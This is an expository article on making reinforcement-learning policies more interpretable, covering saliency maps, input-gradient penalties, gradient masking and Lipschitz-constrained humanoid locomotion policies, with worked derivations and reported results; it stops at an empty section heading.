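# Training reinforcement-learning policies to be easier to interpret: input-gradient penalties, built-in structure and their costs

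## What it means to interpret a policy, and what can be changed in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The result is usually a neural network, and people can't tell from its weights why it steered left instead of right. Interpretable reinforcement learning aims to produce decision-makers that people can understand, largely because engineers want to inspect a system before it drives a car or recommends a treatment. Much of this work analyses a finished network. Other researchers add a term to the training objective, restrict the form of the network, or alter what the program observes while it learns, hoping that the result will be easier to explain. These changes often reduce performance or increase computing time.

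### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an *observation* $s$, such as a frame of a video game, chooses an *action* $a$, and then receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has tied to success at the task. The *state* is the full situation, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the two, but many papers write $s$ for both.

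The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the discounted sum of rewards

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 100 steps cuts a reward to a little over a third of its face value. The *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ when the agent observes $s$. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the return to expect from taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. Some agents learn only $Q$ and take the action with the highest value. Actor-critic agents train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of value (the critic), so anyone who wants to explain such an agent has to decide which of the two to explain.

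Two training algorithms recur in this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and making several passes of updates over it. Its clipped objective removes the incentive to change action probabilities too much at once. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and rewards the agent for randomness as well as for success.

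An image classifier trains on a fixed set of pictures, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting. Adding a term to the agent's loss changes its behaviour, which changes the observations it learns from next. A penalty that is harmless in a classifier could therefore stop an agent from ever reaching the part of the game that has rewards.

### Explaining a finished network, or training a clearer one

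*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) uses "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an operation that someone performs afterwards, using a proxy. A short decision tree is interpretable in this sense, while a heat map laid over a game frame explains a network after the fact without making the network itself any more interpretable.

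A proxy can misrepresent what it stands for. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of importance maps in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, and add that even a correct map shows which inputs are important but not why. They want researchers to build policies from rules over objects and relations instead. They also concede that the field lacks agreed definitions and a good way to compare different kinds of policy, such as a tree and a program. One candidate measure from general machine learning is simulatability, the time a person needs to compute the model's output by hand.

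In practice, some methods do not fit clearly into either camp. A gradient penalty makes the maps drawn from a policy cleaner but leaves the policy an opaque network, so it meets neither camp's strict definition of interpretability. A decision tree trained to imitate a network can fall into either camp, depending on how it is used. If an engineer deploys the tree, the tree is the policy and its rules are the real reasons for its actions. If the network still chooses the actions and the tree is only used to explain them, the tree is another proxy, and on some observations its action will differ from the network's.

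Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 54 that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit an understandable surrogate to an opaque one. Half of those surrogates are decision trees. According to Kohler and colleagues, trees that imitate networks tend to grow too many nodes for people to follow, while direct training gives simpler policies but is unstable and has little theory behind it.

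Interpreting a policy can also mean different things depending on what the person asking wants to know. Suppose a driving policy brakes. One engineer asks which inputs mattered, and highlighting the truck ahead answers her question. Another asks which concept or rule the policy applied, such as "brake when the gap ahead is under ten metres". A third asks what each part of the network did, including which units computed the gap and whether disabling them would impair braking but not steering. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, the highlighted truck is equally consistent with the ten-metre rule and with a policy that brakes whenever something dark fills the lower half of the frame.

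### The input gradient and saliency maps

A *saliency map* gives each input feature or pixel a score that is meant to show how much it matters to the decision. The cheapest way to get one is to differentiate. Let $f(s)$ be a number that the network computes, such as $Q(s,a)$ or the probability of the chosen action. The *input gradient* is the vector of derivatives $\partial f(s)/\partial s_i$, one for each input feature $s_i$, and the simplest *gradient-based saliency* is its absolute value:

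$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced maps of these scores for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

A policy has several outputs, so somebody has to choose $f$, and the choice has consequences. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, weight the derivative of each action's probability by that probability:

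$$g_i = \left|\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a|s)}{\partial s_i}\right|$$

The expression inside the bars is half the derivative of $\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2$, which grows as the policy concentrates on one action. The score therefore measures how much a pixel affects how concentrated the policy is. If two actions are equally likely and changing a pixel only shifts probability between them, the pixel scores zero, even though it may well determine which action the agent takes.

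A related problem is that the gradient map fades as the policy becomes more confident. In a policy with two actions and a sigmoid output, the derivative of an action's probability contains the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when one action has a probability of 99%. Xing and colleagues divide each map by its own maximum, which hides the fading and makes a nearly blank map look as definite as any other.

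*Perturbation-based saliency* measures how much the network's output changes when part of the input is altered, without using derivatives. If $s$ is the original observation and $s'$ is the altered one, the score can be $|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$ for an agent that learns action values, or $D_{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s'))$ for a policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ.

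The version that most later work copies comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blur a small round patch of the frame, centred on pixel $(i,j)$, and compute

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi_u(s) - \pi_u(s')\|^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities at its last step. Logits gave them sharper maps than probabilities did, as one would expect from the fading just described. The blur takes away information about where something is. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the network gets a smudge and the ball's position becomes uncertain.

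Greydanus and colleagues also offer a hypothesis about why their maps are easier to read than plain gradients. The gradient shows which tiny change to the input would raise the output most, but that change may not look like anything that could happen in the game. Their score approximates the squared slope in the direction of the blur, so every change it measures at least has a visual meaning.

A Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time seemed to be luring it out of position before a winning shot. The saliency maps showed, as watching the game had not, that the policy was sensitive to little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and was not sensitive even to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism and had overfitted to that one opponent.

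Perturbation is slow. Greydanus and colleagues fed their agents frames of 80 by 80 pixels and scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which still took 256 extra runs of the network per frame. Blurring also tests only one place at a time, so if a frame shows the same cue twice, blurring either copy may change nothing, and both will look unimportant. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules, is somewhere between gradient and perturbation maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers it on the grounds that it is typically sharper than gradients and needs less computation than perturbation.

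### Do gradient maps work on reinforcement-learning agents?

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which makes one change to the backward pass of the gradient method. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), it zeroes the value at any unit that had a negative activation in the forward pass or receives a negative contribution in the backward pass.

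Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tested six saliency methods on four kinds of agent playing the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients were so noisy that the researchers considered them very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable results, where "stable" means that the highlights appear on most frames of a video. The other four methods were variants of Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a convolutional layer. One of these variants picked out game features in a Seaquest agent after 325 episodes, whereas the agent's rewards showed no sign of learning until about 1,500 episodes.

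The debugging examples are the most persuasive part of the paper. One agent scored over 3,000 points despite two wiring mistakes in its network, so its score didn't reveal them. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the branch that estimates the value of a state, where the mistakes were. Another agent had learned to stay at one depth in Seaquest and shoot whatever came along. The gradients were strong around fish at that depth and nearly absent around the others, so the agent would probably fail if the fish changed their routes.

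Rosynski and colleagues also argue that a well-known objection to guided backpropagation does not seem to apply to reinforcement-learning policies. Adebayo and colleagues had argued in 2018 that the method behaves like an edge detector and does not reflect what the model has learned, since its maps look much the same after the network's weights are randomised. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had reached a similar view through theory in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, arguing that the method partly reconstructs the input image in a way unrelated to the network's decisions. Rosynski and colleagues' evidence is thin for such a strong claim, because they judged the maps by eye and list no experiment with randomised weights, which is the test at issue. The uneven highlighting of the fish gives their view some support, because a pure edge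 detector would have outlined all of them. But they also report that even the Grad-CAM methods, which are supposed to be specific to an action, never singled out the feature that decided the action.

Xing and colleagues got worse results from gradient methods. They trained a PPO policy on a small grid-world task in which a red agent must fetch a green object and ignore a yellow and a blue one. Five gradient methods, including guided backpropagation, gave noisy maps with noticeable saliency on things irrelevant to the task, while two perturbation methods marked only the agent and its target. They cite Rosynski and colleagues as evidence that gradient maps are generally poor, though Rosynski and colleagues were less critical themselves. Both papers found that the plain gradient gives poor maps, and most of the training methods try to clean up that gradient.

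### Copying a policy, and attacking one

*Policy distillation* trains a student policy $\pi_{\text{student}}$ to reproduce the action probabilities of a trained teacher $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_c}\big[D(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s),\, \pi_{\text{student}}(s))\big]$$

Here $D$ is a distance such as the KL divergence or the mean squared error, and $\pi_c$ is the policy that acts in the environment and so supplies the observations. Either the teacher or the student can be $\pi_c$. If only the teacher acts, the student never trains on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Distillation is useful for interpretability because the teacher has already learned good behaviour. The student can be a different kind of model, or can be trained with an extra loss term, while matching the teacher's probabilities keeps its behaviour close to the teacher's.

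A common measure of how well a student policy copies its teacher is the share of observations on which both choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) reports this agreement for decision trees and linear models that imitate PPO and two other kinds of agent. For two Atari games, it reports no logistic-regression score for one of the algorithms because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A student can perfectly match a policy that always chooses the same action, but we learn little from that agreement.

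An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to the input that an attacker chooses to make the network act badly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does it in one step. Take the action $a^*$ to which the policy gives the highest probability, define the loss $L(s) = -\log \pi(a^*|s)$, and move every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises that loss:

$$s' = s + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big)$$

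Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. It is slower, but it is usually a stronger attack because it can follow a curved loss surface.

To a first approximation, FGSM raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute input gradients, so small gradients add up over many pixels. With 6,400 pixels, an average absolute gradient of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss rises by 0.64, enough to lower an action's probability from 90% to about 47%. The attack and the gradient-based map both depend on the input gradient, so penalizing it might give cleaner maps as well as a more robust policy.

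### Which method serves which wish

Researchers can change the loss, the network or the training data, and some methods change more than one. For example, *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the gradient of a value function, masks out all but the top-ranked pixels and uses the result to guide what the network learns to represent. In the table, a concept bottleneck is a layer that all information must pass through and whose units each stand for a named concept. A sparse network has mostly zero connection weights.

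| What the user wants to know | Method | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | Penalise the input gradient everywhere | Loss |
| Which inputs mattered | Train the gradients to match a chosen explanation | Loss, often that of a distilled student |
| Which inputs mattered | Restrict the agent to a small part of the image | Loss, network or both |
| Which inputs mattered | Vary the irrelevant parts of the observation | Training data |
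| Which concepts or rules applied | Concept bottleneck | Network, plus a loss on the concepts |
| Which concepts or rules applied | Decision tree, rule set or program | Network, which the readable model replaces |
| Which parts of the network did what | Sparse connections | Loss or network |
| Which parts of the network did what | Separate modules | Network |

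## Penalising the input gradient everywhere

The simplest remedy for a noisy input gradient is to shrink it during training. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun did this in 1992, calling it *double backpropagation* and hoping to reduce errors on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, restated the method for modern image classifiers and asked whether it also made them harder to fool and easier to interpret. The penalty covers every input, so nobody has to decide beforehand which inputs should matter. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, treats it as a special case of a penalty on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant, where every input is marked.

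### One training step

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the loss is

$$H(y,\hat y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\|_2^2$$

where $\hat y$ is the network's vector of class probabilities and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which here is just minus the log of the probability given to the correct label. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Drucker and LeCun used a squared-error loss in place of $H$.) A training step goes as follows.

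1. Run the network forwards on $x$ and compute $H$.
2. Run backpropagation from $H$ to the input, which gives the input gradient $g = \nabla_x H$. Keep the record of this calculation, because step 4 differentiates through it.
3. Square the entries of $g$, add them up, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to $H$.
4. Run backpropagation again, this time from the total to the weights $\theta$, and update them.

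Step 4 involves second derivatives, but the software never has to build a full matrix of them. It only needs one matrix multiplied by $g$, which for a small number $h$ is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \|g\|^2 \approx \frac{2}{h}\Big(\nabla_\theta H(x + hg) - \nabla_\theta H(x)\Big)$$

The point $x + hg$ is the input after a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The penalty therefore compares the weight gradients at the original input and at a slightly attacked one, so it is closely related to *adversarial training*, which trains the network directly on attacked inputs.

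In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the penalty slightly more than doubled the time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it. Their training curves also suggest that penalised networks need more batches to converge. In reinforcement learning, part of the training time is spent running the simulator, which the penalty doesn't slow down, so the total slowdown may be smaller.

The choice of activation function matters more than usual. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,z)$, so its slope is either 0 or 1 and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. The logits of a ReLU network are therefore piecewise linear, with an input gradient that is constant inside each piece and jumps at the border. The penalty can still shrink the weights that are active in the current piece. But step 4 carries no information about how close the border is or how steep the next piece is,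 so a policy can have a small gradient at $x$ and a large one very close to $x$. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, has a slope that changes gradually, so its second derivative carries some of that information. Ross and Doshi-Velez also warn that automatic differentiation software does not support second derivatives for every operation.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar name for a different method. That method penalises the gradient of a language model's training objective with respect to the model's parameters rather than its input.

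### What to differentiate when there is no correct label

There is no correct action to compare a policy's output with, so the trainer has to replace $H$. The obvious candidates are the training loss, the action value and the log-probability of an action.

The training loss is a poor choice for the gradient penalty. At the start of a PPO update, the loss on one step of experience behaves like $-A\log\pi(a|s)$, where the *advantage* $A$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. Its squared input gradient is $A^2\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2$. The factor $A^2$ makes the penalty large where the outcome was surprising, even if only by luck, and close to zero where the action did about as well as expected. The penalty is also zero on any step where PPO's clipping is active.

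Penalising the gradient of $Q(s,a)$ makes sense for an agent that learns only action values, but the size of the penalty depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the penalty 100 times larger. $Q$ also reflects how good the situation is, as well as which action is best. If a truck ahead lowers the value of every action equally, the penalty discourages the network from responding to the truck, even though this response doesn't affect what the agent does. Subtracting the average of $Q$ over actions before differentiating removes this second problem.

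That leaves $\log\pi(a|s)$, averaged over the policy's own actions:

$$P(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a|s)\|^2$$

The gradients have to be squared before they are averaged over actions, because the average of the unsquared gradients is always zero: $\sum_a \pi\,\nabla_s\log\pi = \sum_a \nabla_s\pi = \nabla_s 1 = 0$. This may explain why, in Ross and Doshi-Velez's comparison of penalties, the penalty seemed to have no effect when they replaced the correct label with the network's own output probabilities. If their code treated those probabilities as constants, the penalty was exactly zero.

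They also tried replacing the label with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, which likewise requires no correct answer. On house-number images, this version was slightly less effective against attacks than the labelled one and sometimes destabilised training, although the labelled version was sometimes more sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$.

### What the penalty on log π measures

The penalty $P(s)$ has a precise meaning. Suppose that a small disturbance $\delta$ changes the observation from $s$ to $s+\delta$. The KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is

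$$D_{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s+\delta)\big) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\big[\log\pi(a|s) - \log\pi(a|s+\delta)\big]$$

Expand the last term to second order in $\delta$:

$$\log\pi(a|s+\delta) \approx \log\pi(a|s) + \delta^\top\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s) + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla_s^2\log\pi(a|s)\,\delta$$

The first terms cancel. The linear term averages to zero over actions, by the identity above. For the quadratic term, differentiating $\log\pi$ twice gives

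$$\nabla_s^2\log\pi = \frac{\nabla_s^2\pi}{\pi} - \nabla_s\log\pi\,\nabla_s\log\pi^\top$$

and the average of the first part is $\sum_a\nabla_s^2\pi = \nabla_s^2 1 = 0$. What remains is

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\,\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)^\top$$

$F$ is the *Fisher information* of the policy with respect to its input, a matrix with one row and one column per input feature. The penalty $P(s)$ is the trace of $F$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Adding independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input gives an expected KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\sigma^2P(s)$. Penalising $P(s)$ therefore trains the policy to keep its action probabilities steady under small random noise.

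The diagonal of $F$ also works as a saliency map. Entry $F_{ii}$ is the average of $(\partial\log\pi/\partial s_i)^2$ over actions. Unlike Xing and colleagues' map, it gives a positive score to a pixel that only shifts probability between two equally likely actions.

### Two ways to lower the penalty

Take a policy with two actions and two input features. Let $p$ be the probability of the first action and let its log-odds be

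$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 3s_1 + 0.2s_2$$

The weights are $w = (3, 0.2)$, with $\|w\|^2 = 9.04$. The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)w$ and the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-pw$. Averaging the squared norms gives

$$P = p(1-p)^2\|w\|^2 + (1-p)p^2\|w\|^2 = p(1-p)\|w\|^2$$

At even odds, the penalty is $P = 0.25 \times 9.04 = 2.26$. At log-odds of 6, where $p$ is about 0.9975, $P$ is about 0.022. The weights and the rule that the policy follows are the same in both cases. The penalty is about a hundred times smaller only because the policy is more confident, which shrinks $p(1-p)$, the same factor that makes gradient maps fade.

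So a policy can lower its penalty by depending less on its input or by becoming more confident. The table shows what happens when training scales both weights up or down.

| Weights | Penalty at $s=(0,0)$ | Penalty at $s=(2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Halved: (1.5, 0.1) | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Original: (3, 0.2) | 2.26 | 0.022 |
| Doubled: (6, 0.4) | 9.04 | 0.0002 |

At $s=(2,0)$, where the policy is already confident, halving the weights increases the penalty and doubling them reduces it. In this example, the penalty's effect on the weights reverses at log-odds of about 2.4, where one action has a probability of about 92%. Above that, gradient descent on the penalty increases the weights, the opposite of what the trainer wanted.

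How much this matters depends on which observations the agent meets. If they are spread evenly over a wide range of $s_1$, the average penalty is proportional to the size of the weights, because close calls contribute more to it than confident cases do, so overall the penalty pushes the weights down. But the agent's actions partly determine what it observes. If it settles into a routine in which every decision is clear-cut, close calls are rare, and becoming more confident is an easier way to reduce the penalty than shrinking the weights. Adding a large constant to the log-odds would also reduce the penalty, since the policy would then choose the same action whatever it observed.

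Entropy helps to tell these cases apart. The two-action policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at even odds and 0.017 nats at log-odds of 6. If the penalty falls while entropy holds steady or rises, the policy has probably weakened its dependence on the input, and a drop in return means that it needed some of that dependence. If the penalty and entropy fall together, the policy has probably saturated. Return may still be high, because a confident policy can be a good one. If the policy saturates early in training, the agent stops exploring and return levels off at a low value. Entropy also falls in ordinary training as an agent learns, so it is best compared with the entropy of an unpenalised run at the same return.

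If the trainer penalises the gradient of the log-odds instead, saturating the policy no longer lowers the penalty, because that gradient is $w$ at every observation, whatever $p$ is. With more than two actions, the equivalent is to subtract the mean logit from each logit and penalise the gradients of the results, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the action probabilities. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest penalties on logits as future work. The uniform-target penalty has the opposite weakness to $P$, because it is lowest when the policy is undecided. In the example it equals $(p-\tfrac12)^2\|w\|^2$, which is zero at even odds and about 2.24 at log-odds of 6.

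None of these penalties distinguishes useful inputs from useless ones. In the example, the penalty pushes on each weight in proportion to its size, so it pushes fifteen times as hard on 3 as on 0.2 and would, by itself, leave their ratio unchanged. The map gets cleaner only because the reward counteracts the penalty on the weight for $s_1$ but not on the weight for $s_2$. If $s_2$ is irrelevant to the task but happens to correlate with success in training, the reward will counteract the penalty on its weight too.

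The method of estimating $P$ also matters when there are many actions or few samples. At log-odds of 6, an estimate that uses only the action the agent took is near zero on 99.75% of steps and near 9 on the rest. Summing over all the actions gives 0.022 every time and takes little compute when there are few actions.

### The evidence from image classifiers

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and letters in assorted typefaces (notMNIST). They compared the gradient penalty with ordinary training, adversarial training and defensive distillation, in which a network trains a second time on its own softened output probabilities. They tried a range of $\lambda$ for the gradient penalty. Among the values that kept at least 97% of normal validation accuracy, they chose the one that did best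 against attacks built on another network.

In a *transferred* attack, the attacker has no access to the target's weights, so they build the altered images against a different network and hope the images also work on the target. Ross and Doshi-Velez built single-step FGSM images against each kind of network and tested them on all the others. When the perturbations were large, the gradient-penalised networks resisted other networks' attacks better than any other kind did. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the perturbation size used in that training.

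The gradient-penalised networks, however, appeared vulnerable to direct attacks, which use images built against the network itself, and those images fooled every other kind of network equally well. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best resistance on SVHN to both direct and ordinary transferred attacks, but even the combination failed against images built on a gradient-penalised network. The paper's claim that the penalty matches or beats adversarial training therefore depends on the attacker not using a gradient-penalised network, a weak assumption because anyone can train one.

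The evidence for interpretability is a set of pictures and a pilot study with 11 people. The pictures show the input gradients of each kind of network, which look smoother and more like the outlines of digits in the penalised networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez say they can't make quantitative claims about this.

The pilot study showed people attacked images, not saliency maps. Each person saw 30 images that had made a network predict a wrong digit chosen by the attacker, and typed the two digits they found most plausible. The networks were ordinary, distilled or trained with the uniform-target penalty. The first two columns of figures below show how often people read the image as the attacker's digit. The last two show how often they found the mistake reasonable, meaning they either named the attacker's digit as plausible or could not recognise any digit.

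| Network | Fooled, MNIST | Fooled, SVHN | Reasonable, MNIST | Reasonable, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Gradient-penalised | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

To fool the penalised network, the attack had to make the image look more like the target digit. This suggests that the network relied more on the digit's strokes than on faint background noise. Ordinary and penalised networks differed in how many unreasonable mistakes they made, but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study left out adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether the gradient penalty is better than adversarial training in this respect. No one tested whether people could use the gradient maps to predict what a network would do.

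### Gradient masking

The distilled networks in the same experiments show how a small gradient can be misleading. Their logits were divided by 50 before being converted to probabilities during training, but not at test time. The test-time logits were therefore far too large, and the probability of the predicted class rounded to 1 in floating point. The gradient of $\log p$ contains the factor $1-p$, which rounded to zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is zero when the gradient is zero, so on MNIST and notMNIST the "attacked" images were usually identical to the originals.

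By that test, the distilled networks looked robust. But when Ross and Doshi-Velez tested them on images built to fool another network, they did no better than undefended networks and often did worse. This is *gradient masking*, in which an attack fails for lack of a usable gradient even though the network is no harder to fool. A targeted attack, which raises the probability of a chosen wrong class, also fooled the distilled networks. The gradient of an unlikely class's log-probability has the factor $p$, where the likely class's has $1-p$, so it does not vanish when the network is confident.

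A saturated policy has the same weakness. In the two-action example with 32-bit arithmetic, $1-p$ rounds to zero at log-odds of about 17, and beyond that FGSM does nothing. Saliency maps fade at much lower log-odds. To check for masking, one can perturb the observations using an attack built against an unpenalised policy, an attack that raises the probability of the policy's least likely action, or random noise. If any of these lowers the return much more than a direct attack of the same size, the direct attack probably failed for lack of a gradient.

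The gradient-penalised classifiers do not fit that description. Direct attacks hurt them more than transferred ones, and they gave more probability than the other networks did to the classes they did not predict. The penalty therefore seems to have lowered their confidence in these experiments. A policy might behave differently, because its reward usually pushes it towards choosing one action with near certainty.

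### Humanoid robots

Roboticists now use the penalty on $\log\pi$, for reasons that have little to do with explanation. Simulated motors can respond instantly, so policies trained in simulation learn to jerk the joints back and forth in ways that real motors can't reproduce. Engineers usually discourage this with extra reward terms for smooth movement, which take a lot of tuning. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies trained with such rewards end up with smaller input gradients, and so penalises the gradient directly.

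A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input, for some fixed $K$. Chen and colleagues begin with a limit of $K^2$ on the largest value of $\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2$ over all states and actions. Nobody can compute that maximum, so they replace it with an average over recorded steps. They then turn the limit into a penalty with a fixed weight $\lambda$, at which point $K$ drops out. The objective for PPO becomes

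$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2\big]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return. In spite of the method's name, this guarantees no Lipschitz bound. A policy can have a small average gradient and still react violently to a few rare observations.

Chen and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk at a commanded speed, with three random seeds per setting. Action jitter measures how abruptly the commanded joint positions change.

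| $\lambda$ | Action jitter | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| 0.001 | 3.69 | 26.32 |
| 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| 0.005 | 2.10 | 23.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

The smallest penalty removed more than 90% of the jitter and reduced the return by 9%. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the return fell by 44%, and the joints moved about a quarter as fast as they did at 0.002. Chen and colleagues chose 0.002, which gave about the same return as smoothness rewards (26.56), and the resulting policies walked on real robots.

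Their policy receives the current observation and a history of earlier ones, and they also compared penalising both with penalising only the current observation. Jitter was 3.21 when the penalty covered both and 7.16 when it covered only the current observation, because the policy could still react sharply to changes in the history. The same could happen with an Atari agent that sees several stacked frames. If the penalty covers only the latest frame, the map for that frame may look clean while the policy gets its information from the others.

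Robot policies choose continuous actions, usually by drawing from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and this changes how a policy can evade the penalty. If $\sigma$ is the same for every action dimension and does not depend on $s$, then

$$\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s) = \frac{J^\top(a-\mu(s))}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_a\big[\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2\big] = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\sigma^2}$$

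where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\mu$ with respect to $s$, and $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. If the policy learns $\sigma$ as well, it can lower the penalty by acting more randomly, with $\mu$ as sensitive as before. Entropy would then rise, where a two-action policy taking the saturated route would show a fall. The evasion matters in practice because engineers often switch the randomness off when they deploy a robot and use $\mu(s)$ alone. Keeping $\sigma$ fixed during training rules it out.

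Engineers can also build a limit on sensitivity into the network's layers. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) does this with spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weight matrix to limit how much the layer can amplify its input. This method needs no input gradient during training, and so no second derivatives.

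An outside comparison was less favourable to the penalty than Chen and colleagues' own. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) reports a velocity-tracking return of 30.73 with the gradient penalty, 36.02 with smoothness rewards and 39.02 with only a light penalty on changes of action. The smoothness rewards also gave smoother leg movements. Panchal and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune the gradient penalty well. Their figures are also a little puzzling, since the average error in tracking the commanded speed was 0.28 for both the gradient penalty and the policy with the highest return. The gradient penalty is still used, for example in *DAMP* (2026), which adds the same term to PPO for a walking humanoid.

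Chen et al. and Panchal et al. measured jitter, energy, return and similar metrics. Neither group drew saliency maps or tested whether people understood the policies better. A smooth policy can still depend on the wrong inputs, so the smoother motion doesn't show that the policy is easier to understand.

He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, come closest to using the gradient as an explanation. In their robot the policy sets a target position for each joint, and a simple controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring with stiffness $K_p$. If someone pushes the joint, the policy observes the new position and moves the target, so the stiffness that the person feels depends on the policy too. He and Nakamura derive it as

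$$K_{eq} \approx K_p(I - \alpha J_\pi)$$

where $J_\pi$ is the derivative of the policy's action with respect to the joint positions, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. An engineer can compute $K_{eq}$ from the policy's gradient and read it as a physical quantity. The training penalty is zero as long as the stiffness stays under a chosen limit and grows with the square of the excess, so unlike Chen and colleagues' penalty it leaves small gradients alone.

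They tested this by hanging a constant load on a simulated robot's hand. With a stiffness limit of 1,000, the measured stiffness was about 1,000 newtons per metre. Lowering the limit to 200 reduced it to about 400, which was still about twice what the specification allowed. He and Nakamura call their constraint physically interpretable, which is a fair description for this one property. But the constraint covers only the response to joint positions, and they did not test whether it helps anyone predict or explain the robot's behaviour.

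### Choosing λ

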